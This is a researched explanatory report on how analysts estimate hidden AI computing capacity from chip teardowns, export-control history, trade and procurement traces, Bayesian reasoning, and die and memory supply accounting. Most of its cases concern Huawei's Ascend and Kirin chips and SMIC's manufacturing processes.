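# Estimating hidden AI development from chip teardowns, trade records, procurement and satellite imagery

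## The chain from hardware traces to model capability

When an AI developer will not disclose how much computing power it has, journalists, independent researchers and intelligence agencies sometimes try to estimate it from physical and commercial traces, such as the chips inside a dismantled device, customs records, government tenders, or a new power line in a satellite image. Training a large AI model leaves such traces because it requires a great deal of hardware. Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, which for a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips working for weeks or months in a building with a heavy power supply. Analysts use "compute" to mean both the computing power available to a developer and the amount of calculation spent on a task. They count calculation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal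 numbers. They measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second.

A forecaster studying a developer that discloses nothing about its work has to reason from what it buys, builds and powers. Most documented cases concern China, because the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to Chinese buyers since 2022. The restrictions gave some buyers a reason to hide their chips and outsiders a reason to count them. The methods apply equally to other countries and to American companies.

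### Who hides, and what they hide

A secret state program hides the most because the government can classify its budget and site. Outsiders may have to rely on construction work, electricity use and gaps in the record of where chips went.

A company with restricted chips usually operates openly. It may publish its models and advertise its services, but it conceals where its hardware came from or whose hardware it rents.

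A laboratory with unreleased models may not be hiding any hardware. Its data centers appear in building permits and investor filings, but the models its staff have trained there are secret. Hardware evidence is therefore easiest to get in this case, although it reveals the least about hidden development.

### From parts to a model

The chain from hardware to capability has four steps: factories turn parts into finished chips, operators wire the chips into clusters, the clusters spend some of their time on training, and the training produces a model with certain abilities. An observer who starts from the parts has to estimate all four steps, and the errors multiply. Suppose each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. If all four errors run the same way, the final estimate is off by a factor of 16. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical combined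 error is a factor of 2^√4, or 4. An observer who starts from a finished cluster has only two steps to estimate, so the typical error is a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7.

**Parts to chips.** An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 contains a die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Manufacturers make each die at a process node, a generation of chipmaking technology conventionally named in nanometers. Advanced packaging joins the die on a common base with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that only a few firms make. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and of the main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced dies. Memory and packaging limited output that year, so an estimate based on dies alone would have been far too high. Failing to subtract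 dies that fail inspection also inflates the estimate.

A survey of Chinese factories would underestimate the supply of AI chips because it would miss stockpiled dies. Much of the current output of Huawei's Ascend chips still uses dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made before export controls tightened, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Production time also affects the estimate. Epoch AI estimates that dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before, so dies counted this month will ship in chips about four months later.

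**Chips to clusters.** Buyers do not always install the chips they buy. In November 2026 Reuters reported that around 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An estimate based on deliveries to Hong Kong would include all of them, although none was yet running a model on the mainland. Chips also wear out, and few counts subtract those that have failed.

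Renting causes the opposite error, because a developer can use chips in a foreign data center that never cross its own border. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attributes more than a third of the compute available to Chinese developers to such remote access, but calls this its least certain figure. Its author asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say.

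**Clusters to training compute.** The arithmetic here is simple:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Outsiders can at best observe the first two terms, the number of chips and their peak speed. Take 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If they reach 40% of that peak for 90 days, the run uses about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At 20% for 45 days, the same chips would perform a quarter as much computation. Analysts who assign a whole cluster to one training run will usually overestimate, since developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. Analysts who add up a whole country's chips overestimate by even more, because rival firms do not pool their hardware. An estimate will be too low if the run lasts longer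 than the analyst assumed, or if the developer links several sites and the analyst knows of only one.

**Training compute to capability.** Better algorithms, better data and training on the outputs of somebody else's stronger model all let a developer get more capability from the same amount of compute. An outsider who assumes ordinary efficiency will then underestimate the model, a risk that observers associate above all with the Chinese company DeepSeek. Failed runs and poor engineering can lead outsiders to overestimate capability instead. Outsiders can test a model and correct their estimate only after its release.

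### H100-equivalents and what they leave out

One chip can do the work of ten others, so estimators convert each type into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute* takes this method from Epoch AI. By its figures, Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is worth about 0.32 H100e and the newer B200 about 2.5.

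Converting chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by arithmetic power can understate their value for inference, or running a finished model, as the H20 shows. Nvidia designed this chip for the Chinese market with little arithmetic power and fast memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million of them before sales stopped in April 2025. At 0.15 H100e apiece, they add up to only 224,000 H100e. But to produce each word during inference, a chip has to fetch the model's stored numbers from memory and does only a few calculations on each, so memory speed limits how fast it can run. Nvidia rated the H20's memory at 4 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100, and ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably the stronger chip for inference. Measured that way, the same purchases were equivalent to 1.5 million H100s or more, nearly seven times the official conversion. The H20 loses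 this advantage when reading a long prompt, which takes more arithmetic. Training and inference also overlap more than they used to, since some newer training methods have the model generate huge numbers of attempts and learn from the good ones.

The H100e unit also leaves out networking. Large training runs are spread over many chips, which must keep exchanging results and waiting for one another. ChinaTalk reports that eight B200s in a group can together read 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes per second with each other. A developer who replaces a few strong chips with many weak ones needs more of this slower traffic between chips. H100e totals don't account for link speed, so Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, counts as one full H100e.

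Comparing chips by their 8-bit performance leaves out the ability of Nvidia's newest chips to calculate with 4-bit numbers at about double the speed. Software and reliability are harder to quantify. It is unclear whether Chinese chips reach their advertised performance in practice, and Nvidia does not service clusters of smuggled chips when they break down.

ChinaTalk compares two imaginary countries that own 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, with the best of them concentrated in a few data centers. The other has about 7 million, mostly weak and scattered. The article concludes that only the first could train the next generation of leading models. The engineering reasoning is sound, but the example doesn't establish that the second country could not, because nobody measured a training run on such hardware and the size of the penalty depends on how well engineers work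 around slow links. Still, an H100e total probably overstates the ability of a stock of many weaker chips to train models, and it understates the ability to serve users where H20s make up much of the stock.

### US export controls, 2022 to 2026

American rules determined which chips Chinese firms could buy openly. An estimator should therefore look for those chips in company accounts and for the others in court files.

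The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released its first broad limits on AI chips on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The limits combined arithmetic performance with the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept nearly all the arithmetic performance but had slower links. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. In October 2023 the Bureau restricted both chips with new limits based on total processing performance and performance relative to die size, and Nvidia turned to the H20. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the controls on high-bandwidth memory that followed on December 2, 2024.

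US policy on chip sales to China then changed several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia to seek a license for the H20, and in August it approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. A rule of January 15, 2026 put such sales under case-by-case review, alongside a 25% import tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). By then regulators no longer relied on processing performance alone. The rule also capped memory bandwidth, according to Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On November 17, 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the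 company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China.

For chips outside China, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses almost worldwide, but by May the Trump administration had said it would not enforce the rule. Guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that the existing license requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Renting compute in other companies' data centers remained largely unrestricted until November 19, 2026, when a rule took effect that requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides Chinese-headquartered firms with "significant" compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total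 processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards.

The same rule requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned operators. Data centers that already serve Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, although AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports an exemption for systems used by online retailers and social media companies. If operators comply, their license applications will give the US government a record of remote access, which estimators have so far had to guess at.

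### How a trace should change a belief

A trace is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the trace if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the trace if it is false)

Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a certain industrial site contains a hidden AI cluster. A satellite image then shows a large new substation. If 80% of hidden clusters would have one, and 40% of ordinary sites of that size, the substation is twice as likely if the site contains a cluster. That doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. If the analyst had instead found a public tender for network switches that few buyers other than AI data centers need, the probability would have risen much more. Perhaps only 30% of hidden clusters would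 leave such a tender, but if only 1% of ordinary sites would, the odds increase by a factor of 30 and the probability rises to about 77%. A hidden cluster is more likely to have the substation than to leave the tender, but the substation is much weaker evidence because factories need substations too.

Finding nothing is also evidence, and it is stronger when the search was more likely to find a hidden cluster. If an inspection of the records would expose 60% of hidden clusters and wrongly flag 5% of innocent sites, finding nothing lowers the original 10% probability to about 4.5%. Analysts can multiply likelihood ratios in this way only when the traces are independent, so two newspapers that rely on the same official count as one trace.

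ChinaTalk's median estimate of chip smuggling in 2025 rose by 30% after a single news report. The estimate came from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the uncertain inputs at random many thousands of times and records the spread of results. The median was 240,000 H100e until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk then raised the lower bound, which moved the median to 312,000. If the chips arrived, the news rules out very low totals. It is much less useful for choosing between 300,000 and 500,000, because a case of that size could easily have come to light with either total.

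The best test of any such inference is a later check against a fact that the estimator had not used and that came from a separate source, such as an audited filing, an inspector's count or the developer's own disclosure. Agreement between two estimates is weaker evidence. ChinaTalk estimated China's compute once from the supply of chips and once from the demand for them, compared the results only at the end, and got roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents both times. It reasonably found the match encouraging, but claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

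## Chip teardowns

An outsider who obtains a chip can directly examine the first step of the chain, from parts to finished chips. In a teardown, engineers take a device apart, slice through its chips and measure structures a few nanometers wide to learn who made the chips and how. The source matters for estimates of hidden compute because a company under export controls may rely on factories at home or on a foreign supplier that is breaking the rules, perhaps unknowingly. A government can quickly cut off the foreign supplier, while domestic output depends on what the factories can do.

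Most public findings come from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that sells teardown reports to the semiconductor industry. In June 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis announced a competing laboratory in Oregon (James, 2026, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*).

### From a device to a factory

The engineers first need a sample of the chip. They can get a phone chip by buying the phone, but AI chips are harder to get because they go into data center servers rather than shops. If a developer kept its chips inside its own buildings, the engineers would have none to buy.

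Analysts next open the package, the casing that holds the die together with its wiring and often its memory, to identify the memory supplier. SemiAnalysis did this with Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes memory dies stacked above the processor die. In one version of the phone, the memory had a Samsung part number. Among phones of a more expensive version, Ahmad and Wagner found both Samsung memory and memory from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. The CXMT package had a date code for week 45 of 2025, but this is the date of packaging, and the silicon inside can be much older.

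Once the die is exposed, the engineers identify the design by reading its markings and photographing its layout. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* distinguishes the Kirin 9000S from Huawei's earlier Kirin 9000 chips by its different part number and arrangement of circuit blocks. A part number alone does not identify the factory, since a designer can switch manufacturers.

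Engineers identify the factory's process by cutting cross-sections of the chip and imaging them with electron microscopes. A scanning electron microscope shows surfaces, while a transmission electron microscope sends electrons through a very thin slice to resolve finer detail. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) combines both with an analysis of the materials in each layer. In a modern transistor, current runs along a thin upright ridge of silicon called the fin, and a strip across it called the gate switches the current on and off. The engineers therefore cut in two directions, across the fins and across the gates, and each cut also exposes different layers of the wiring above.

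A slice covers very little of the chip, and analysts can easily cut in the wrong place. The closest views in the Kirin 9030 teardown were 321 nanometers wide, on a die of about 140 square millimeters. SemiAnalysis aimed one cut at the graphics processor's logic and found rows with three fins of one type and five of the other, which looked like an unusual kind of logic. A chemical map of the slice showed that the cut had landed on a block of memory beside the logic.

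From the images the engineers measure pitches, the distances at which fins, gates and wires repeat. They also measure the height of a standard cell, the small block that designers repeat in rows to build logic. Gate pitch multiplied by cell height gives the area a transistor needs, and so the density of the process. SemiAnalysis calculates density as a weighted average over two common circuits:

density = 0.6 × density of a two-input logic gate + 0.4 × density of a scan flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit)

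Pitches are also evidence of how the factory printed the pattern. Export bans keep the Dutch company ASML from selling China machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), so Chinese factories use deep ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometers instead of 13.5 (heise online, *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*). To get fine lines with deep ultraviolet light, a factory prints coarse lines and multiplies them in later steps. The Kirin 9030's fins are about 32 nanometers apart. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, printed lines 128 nanometers apart and doubled them twice, since 128 ÷ 4 = 32. They could tell double from quadruple patterning from the pitch, but did not try to determine which wavelength printed any layer.

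Finally, the engineers match the dimensions to a process they already know. SemiAnalysis cut open a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process, and measured the two chips side by side. A match on one dimension is weak evidence, because competing factories often arrive at similar values. The evidence is convincing when fins, gates, wires and layout all match the same process. TechInsights sometimes adds electrical tests. For *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis*, it measured individual transistors in one of the chip's processor cores.

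### The Kirin 9000S, 2023

Huawei lost access to TSMC in late 2020 and for a time had to buy phone processors from the American company Qualcomm, in versions limited to 4G. At the end of summer 2023, it released the Mate 60 Pro with its own processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights announced about 24 hours after getting the phone that SMIC had made the chip on a 7-nanometer process called N+2, according to Design & Reuse's *TechInsights Finds SMIC 7nm (N+2) in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (2023).

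TechInsights attributed the chip to SMIC from identifying features on the die, then narrowed down the process. The structures were smaller than in SMIC's 14-nanometer chips but larger than in the 5-nanometer chips TechInsights had examined, and the pitches of gates, fins and lower wires were consistent with a 7-nanometer process. The die's size could not have identified the manufacturer or the process, because at 107 square millimeters it was only 2% larger than the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on its 5-nanometer process.

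SMIC had shipped simpler 7-nanometer chips before, as SemiAnalysis reported in 2022. The new finding was that it could make a complex processor of this class for a phone on general sale. The number of dies SMIC discarded for each working one remained unknown. The finding also made it natural to assume that SMIC made Huawei's AI chips too.

### TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips

Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (October 2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's AI accelerators and found an Ascend 910B chip made by TSMC. The article relied on people familiar with an unpublished TechInsights report. Huawei and TSMC both denied working together in recent years.

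Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* pointed out that the die might have been left over from legal deliveries, since TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei and needed a US license to supply the company only after September 15, 2020. Finding a TSMC die in the package therefore did little to show whether it came from old legal stock or new illegal supply, because either would explain it about equally well.

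On October 26, sources told Reuters that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in Huawei's 910B, and that TSMC had suspended shipments to it (*TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*, 2024). A recent order for that chip from another company is hard to explain if Huawei was only using up old stock. Chinascope reports that TSMC notified the US government, and that the Commerce Department said it knew of reports of possible violations but would not comment on any investigation. Sophgo, an affiliate of the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, denied wrongdoing, according to Contrary Research.

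Six months later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometer wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into dies, through Sophgo. They added that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of both the 910B and its successor, the 910C, and found TSMC dies in all of them.

In August 2025, TechInsights announced that it had completed initial analyses of the 910C (TechInsights, 2025). In October it said that several samples contained TSMC dies and memory from the Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A fuller text of the story, which a forum user reposted as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, identifies the memory as HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, and reports that Samsung's and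 SK Hynix's parts were in different samples. Both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

Notebookcheck quotes TSMC as replying that the 910C contained the same die that TechInsights had examined in October 2024, not "a more recently manufactured die," and that it had since halted production and sales of those chips. TSMC has an obvious interest in this account. Another laboratory could compare the two dies to check whether they share a design. It would be harder to show that TSMC made no more of them after October 2024, because a later die from the same production line would look the same. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues passed on a rumor that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company, but they could not verify it. The dies more likely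 came from old stock, since Huawei had bought far more than it could use at once. *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (TrendForce, 2025) gives a think tank's estimate of over 2 million.

### Mistaken inferences

Huawei designs the 910C in China, but the samples contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. Patel and colleagues call it a common misconception that the chip "is made in China." People who believed this had good evidence that SMIC could produce 7-nanometer chips, but they took it as evidence that SMIC was producing the 910C's dies. Anyone who based an estimate of China's AI chip output on that mistake would have credited SMIC with TSMC's production and missed how exposed Huawei was to losing its supplier.

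In 2025 many observers wrongly expected the Kirin X90, a laptop processor, to be the first chip from a new SMIC process equivalent to 5 nanometers, and some wrote as if it were. The headline of PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* included the phrase "Huawei's new 5nm chip." On June 23, TechInsights reported in *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) that SMIC had made the X90 on N+2. The Standard noted that this was the same process used for the chip in the August 2023 phone, so the laptop was not evidence of progress in manufacturing. The year before, a leak had described the Kirin 9020 phone chip as a 6-nanometer chip, but TechInsights found that it was a 7-nanometer chip, according to Sohail.

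The Kirin 9006C, another laptop chip, really was a 5-nanometer chip, but TechInsights found that TSMC had made it in 2020, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC*. Some observers had concluded that SMIC had mastered 5 nanometers. A new product can contain a die several years old, and this one dated from when Huawei could still legally buy from TSMC.

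### The Kirin 9030 and the name of its node

N+3, the successor to N+2, arrived in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030 of Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights confirmed this in December, and SemiAnalysis published detailed measurements in June 2026. The table compares the Kirin 9030 with the Helio G99, which TSMC manufactures. All figures are in nanometers except those in the last row.

| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
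|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30–32 | 34 |
| Gate pitch | 57 | 57 |
| Standard cell height | 228 | 240 |
| Wire pitch, lowest layer (M0) | 32.5 | about 40 |
| Wire pitch, next layer (M1) | 38 | about 57 |
| Wire pitch, third layer (M2) | 40 | about 40 |
| Million transistors per square millimeter | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The two processes have the same gate pitch, so their difference in density comes entirely from cell height. The ratio of the cell heights is 240 ÷ 228, or 1.05, and multiplying the density of 107.7 by 1.05 gives about 113. Compared with N+2, SMIC shrank both gate pitch and cell height by about 9.5%, which reduces cell area by 18%.

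Ahmad and Wagner warn that their absolute numbers are approximate because they come from only a few cuts. On their reference chip, for example, they measured a pitch of about 43 nanometers on one wiring layer where N6 should have about 40, probably because the wires were sparse at that spot. They trust the differences between the two chips more than the absolute numbers.

A single measurement from a teardown can be misleading. SMIC's N+3 process as a whole is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's far more advanced 18A process, yet its tightest wires are closer together, at 32.5 nanometers compared with 36 nanometers in the first 18A processors. The 32.5-nanometer spacing is for short wires inside a cell.

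TechInsights had reached a similar conclusion. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes the process as an evolution of SMIC's 7-nanometer technology, "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung. The two laboratories compete for the same customers, and SemiAnalysis disparages TechInsights in the same report that supports its conclusion. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that the conclusion is right, although SemiAnalysis knew TechInsights' published conclusion when it wrote its report. TechInsights reserves its density figures for subscribers, so the public cannot compare the two firms' numbers.

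Names for N+3 varied much more. Before any teardown, it was called "5nm-equivalent." A week after TechInsights' December conclusion, the firm's *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology." The next month, the firm used "7nm" in the title of *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series Floorplan* (2026). Tom's Hardware placed the process between 7 and 5 nanometers, and heise online compared it to an improved 7-nanometer process such as TSMC's N7. SemiAnalysis called it SMIC's third-generation 7-nanometer process, with the density of N6.

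None of them disputed a measurement. A node's name does not refer to any length on the chip, so naming another company's process means choosing a metric and a process to compare it with. N+3 is comparable to N6 in density but looks older in power consumption. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 and draws 1 watt against 4.5, although part of that gap is due to the design of the cores rather than SMIC's process. Measured density is a better basis for estimates than the node's name. Ahmad and Wagner put TSMC's 5-nanometer process at roughly 138 million transistors per square millimeter, so anyone who took "5nm" at face value would overestimate the number of transistors SMIC fits in a given area by about a fifth.

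### The Kirin 9050 Pro, autumn 2026

Huawei's next chip made density harder to interpret. The Kirin 9050 Pro, launched on September 7, 2026, stacks two layers of circuits, according to TechNode (2026). IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reported that the analysis group Kurnal Insights published photographs on September 30 of two dies, each measuring 120.65 square millimeters. The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip and reconstructed its interior in three dimensions. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that copper contacts bond the two dies face to face and that about 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals to them from below.

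The teardown found that the upper die in Huawei's LogicFolding design does most of the computing, while the lower one is mostly cache and input-output circuits (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). This is more modest than the stacking of logic on logic that the name suggests. Most of the large blocks do extend over both dies, though, with a core's execution units above and its cache directly below, which shortens the wires between them.

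Bùi reports that SMIC made the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this, and IT之家 attributes the same conclusion to a social media analyst who worked from the die photographs. This is weaker evidence than the pitch tables available for the Kirin 9030.

Huawei reports that transistor density rose from 155 million per square millimeter in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million in the new chip. The first figure is 37% higher than SemiAnalysis's 113.4 million for the same process. The 9030 has a single layer, so stacking cannot explain the gap, and Huawei probably counts transistors differently. Ahmad and Wagner had warned that Huawei would calculate the new chip's density by dividing the transistors in all layers by the area of one. If it did, the new chip has 119 million per square millimeter in each layer, less than Huawei claimed for the older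 chip. The increase does not reflect progress in SMIC's manufacturing, and Huawei itself says the gain does not depend on a finer process.

### Quantity, yield and current production

Teardowns have a good record of identifying where a chip came from and what technology went into it. They have corrected rumors in both directions, and later evidence has supported their findings, most clearly when Sophgo's orders turned out to match the die in the 910B. They are much less reliable for estimating how many chips exist, what share of dies work, and what a factory is making now.

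Teardowns cover few chips, which limits what they can show about a whole product line. Suppose a laboratory opens three Ascend chips and finds TSMC dies in all of them. If a share s of all Ascend chips had SMIC dies instead, the probability of missing them three times would be (1 − s)³. This falls to 5% only when s reaches 63%, so three samples cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that half of all Ascend chips have SMIC dies. Ten samples would lower the limit to 26%, and lowering it to 5% would take 59. These figures assume random sampling, but in practice laboratories open whatever chips they can get. Several chips from one server probably come from the same batch and provide little more evidence than one. Chips of the same model can also differ, as two samples of the 910C had memory from different suppliers.

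A teardown reveals almost nothing about yield, the share of dies that work, because every chip on sale is one that passed. Analysts can only infer yield indirectly. 3DTested quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights as expecting "significant yield challenges" for N+3 because SMIC prints such fine wires with older machines. The analyst in IT之家's report guessed that yields of the finished Kirin 9050 Pro might be low because Huawei used it only in the more expensive models of its Mate 90 series. Both guesses are plausible, but a company may also restrict a new chip to its top models to sell more of those models.

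Old stock is the greatest problem in estimating current production from teardowns. A 910C opened in 2025 may contain what TSMC was tricked into making in 2024 and provide no evidence of SMIC's output since then. Tracking that output would require recent samples from many shipments. These may become harder to get: in October 2025 China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*.

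## Chip production estimated from dies and memory

A teardown can show where a chip's parts came from. To estimate how many chips a company makes, analysts count the parts it can get and work out which one runs out first. For Huawei's Ascend chips, they count wafers and memory stacks.

### The scarcest input

The scarcest of dies, memory and packaging caps output:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield

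finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages the line can assemble)

Packaging yield applies to all three inputs because a failed package usually ruins the dies and memory inside it.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimeters each, according to Epoch AI, and 128 gigabytes of memory, which takes eight 16-gigabyte stacks. A standard 300-millimeter wafer holds about 77 complete dies of this size. If SMIC sets aside 5,000 wafers a month for the 910C, those wafers hold about 4.6 million dies over a year. The table shows how many finished chips the dies and the memory would each allow if Huawei also has 6 million memory stacks, 80% of packages work, and the packaging line has spare capacity.

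| Die yield | Good dies | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.92 million | 370,000 | 600,000 | 370,000 |
| 40% | 1.85 million | 740,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| 60% | 2.77 million | 1.11 million | 600,000 | 600,000 |

Chip output rises with yield until yield reaches about 32%. Above that, memory limits output and the extra dies pile up in storage. An analyst who is sure that memory is the scarcest input can therefore estimate output without knowing the yield, which outsiders can rarely observe.

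When dies are the scarcest input, the yield matters a great deal, and it depends on the size of the die. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area:

die yield = e<sup>−(defects per unit of area × die area)</sup>

In Epoch AI's example, a phone processor of 137 square millimeters has an assumed yield of 70%, while a die of 800 square millimeters with the same defect density would yield only 12%. By the same formula, the 910C's dies would yield about 18%, so an analyst who used the phone chip's yield would overestimate the output of good dies nearly fourfold. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, which would yield about 35%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller dies for their higher yield.

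### Huawei's stock of dies and memory

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) applied this accounting to Huawei for SemiAnalysis and estimated that it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. An earlier SemiAnalysis report had calculated that the same number of dies would make 800,000 of the older 910B, which uses one die, and 1.05 million of the 910C (Patel and colleagues). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and projected 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs.

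Those two years of shipments would take about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if one package in five failed. The TSMC stock could have supplied all of them. Even an exact count of Ascend shipments in those years would therefore be of almost no use for estimating SMIC's output.

Memory was scarcer than dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls. The researchers expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025. They forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory. They therefore predicted that output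 would fall steeply just as SMIC became able to supply plenty of dies.

Their die arithmetic contains at least one error. They write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month," but that many wafers would hold only about 1.5 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every die worked. Millions per year would be plausible.

Estimates of what remains in a stockpile are fragile because they subtract one large uncertain number from another. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It then subtracted 7.6 million for about 300,000 910Bs, at four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, at eight, with a packaging yield of 80%. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000, and if it got 90%, 410,000. Epoch AI also estimated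 that the use of smuggled memory in 2025 had left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, but it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

### The Commerce Department's 200,000

On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000," according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Three months later, SemiAnalysis projected a figure four times as high.

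The two numbers may not measure the same thing. SemiAnalysis counted finished chips, regardless of who made the dies. Kessler spoke of capacity, which could mean only what Chinese factories can make themselves, and it is unclear from the quoted testimony whether he counted chips with stockpiled TSMC dies. But he also expected most or all of the 200,000 to go to companies within China, which sounds like a forecast of finished chips. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) treated the figure as the number Huawei would be able to make. It also matches the number of 910Cs that Huawei told customers it was ready to sell in 2025, which excluded about 100,000 for its own cloud business, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

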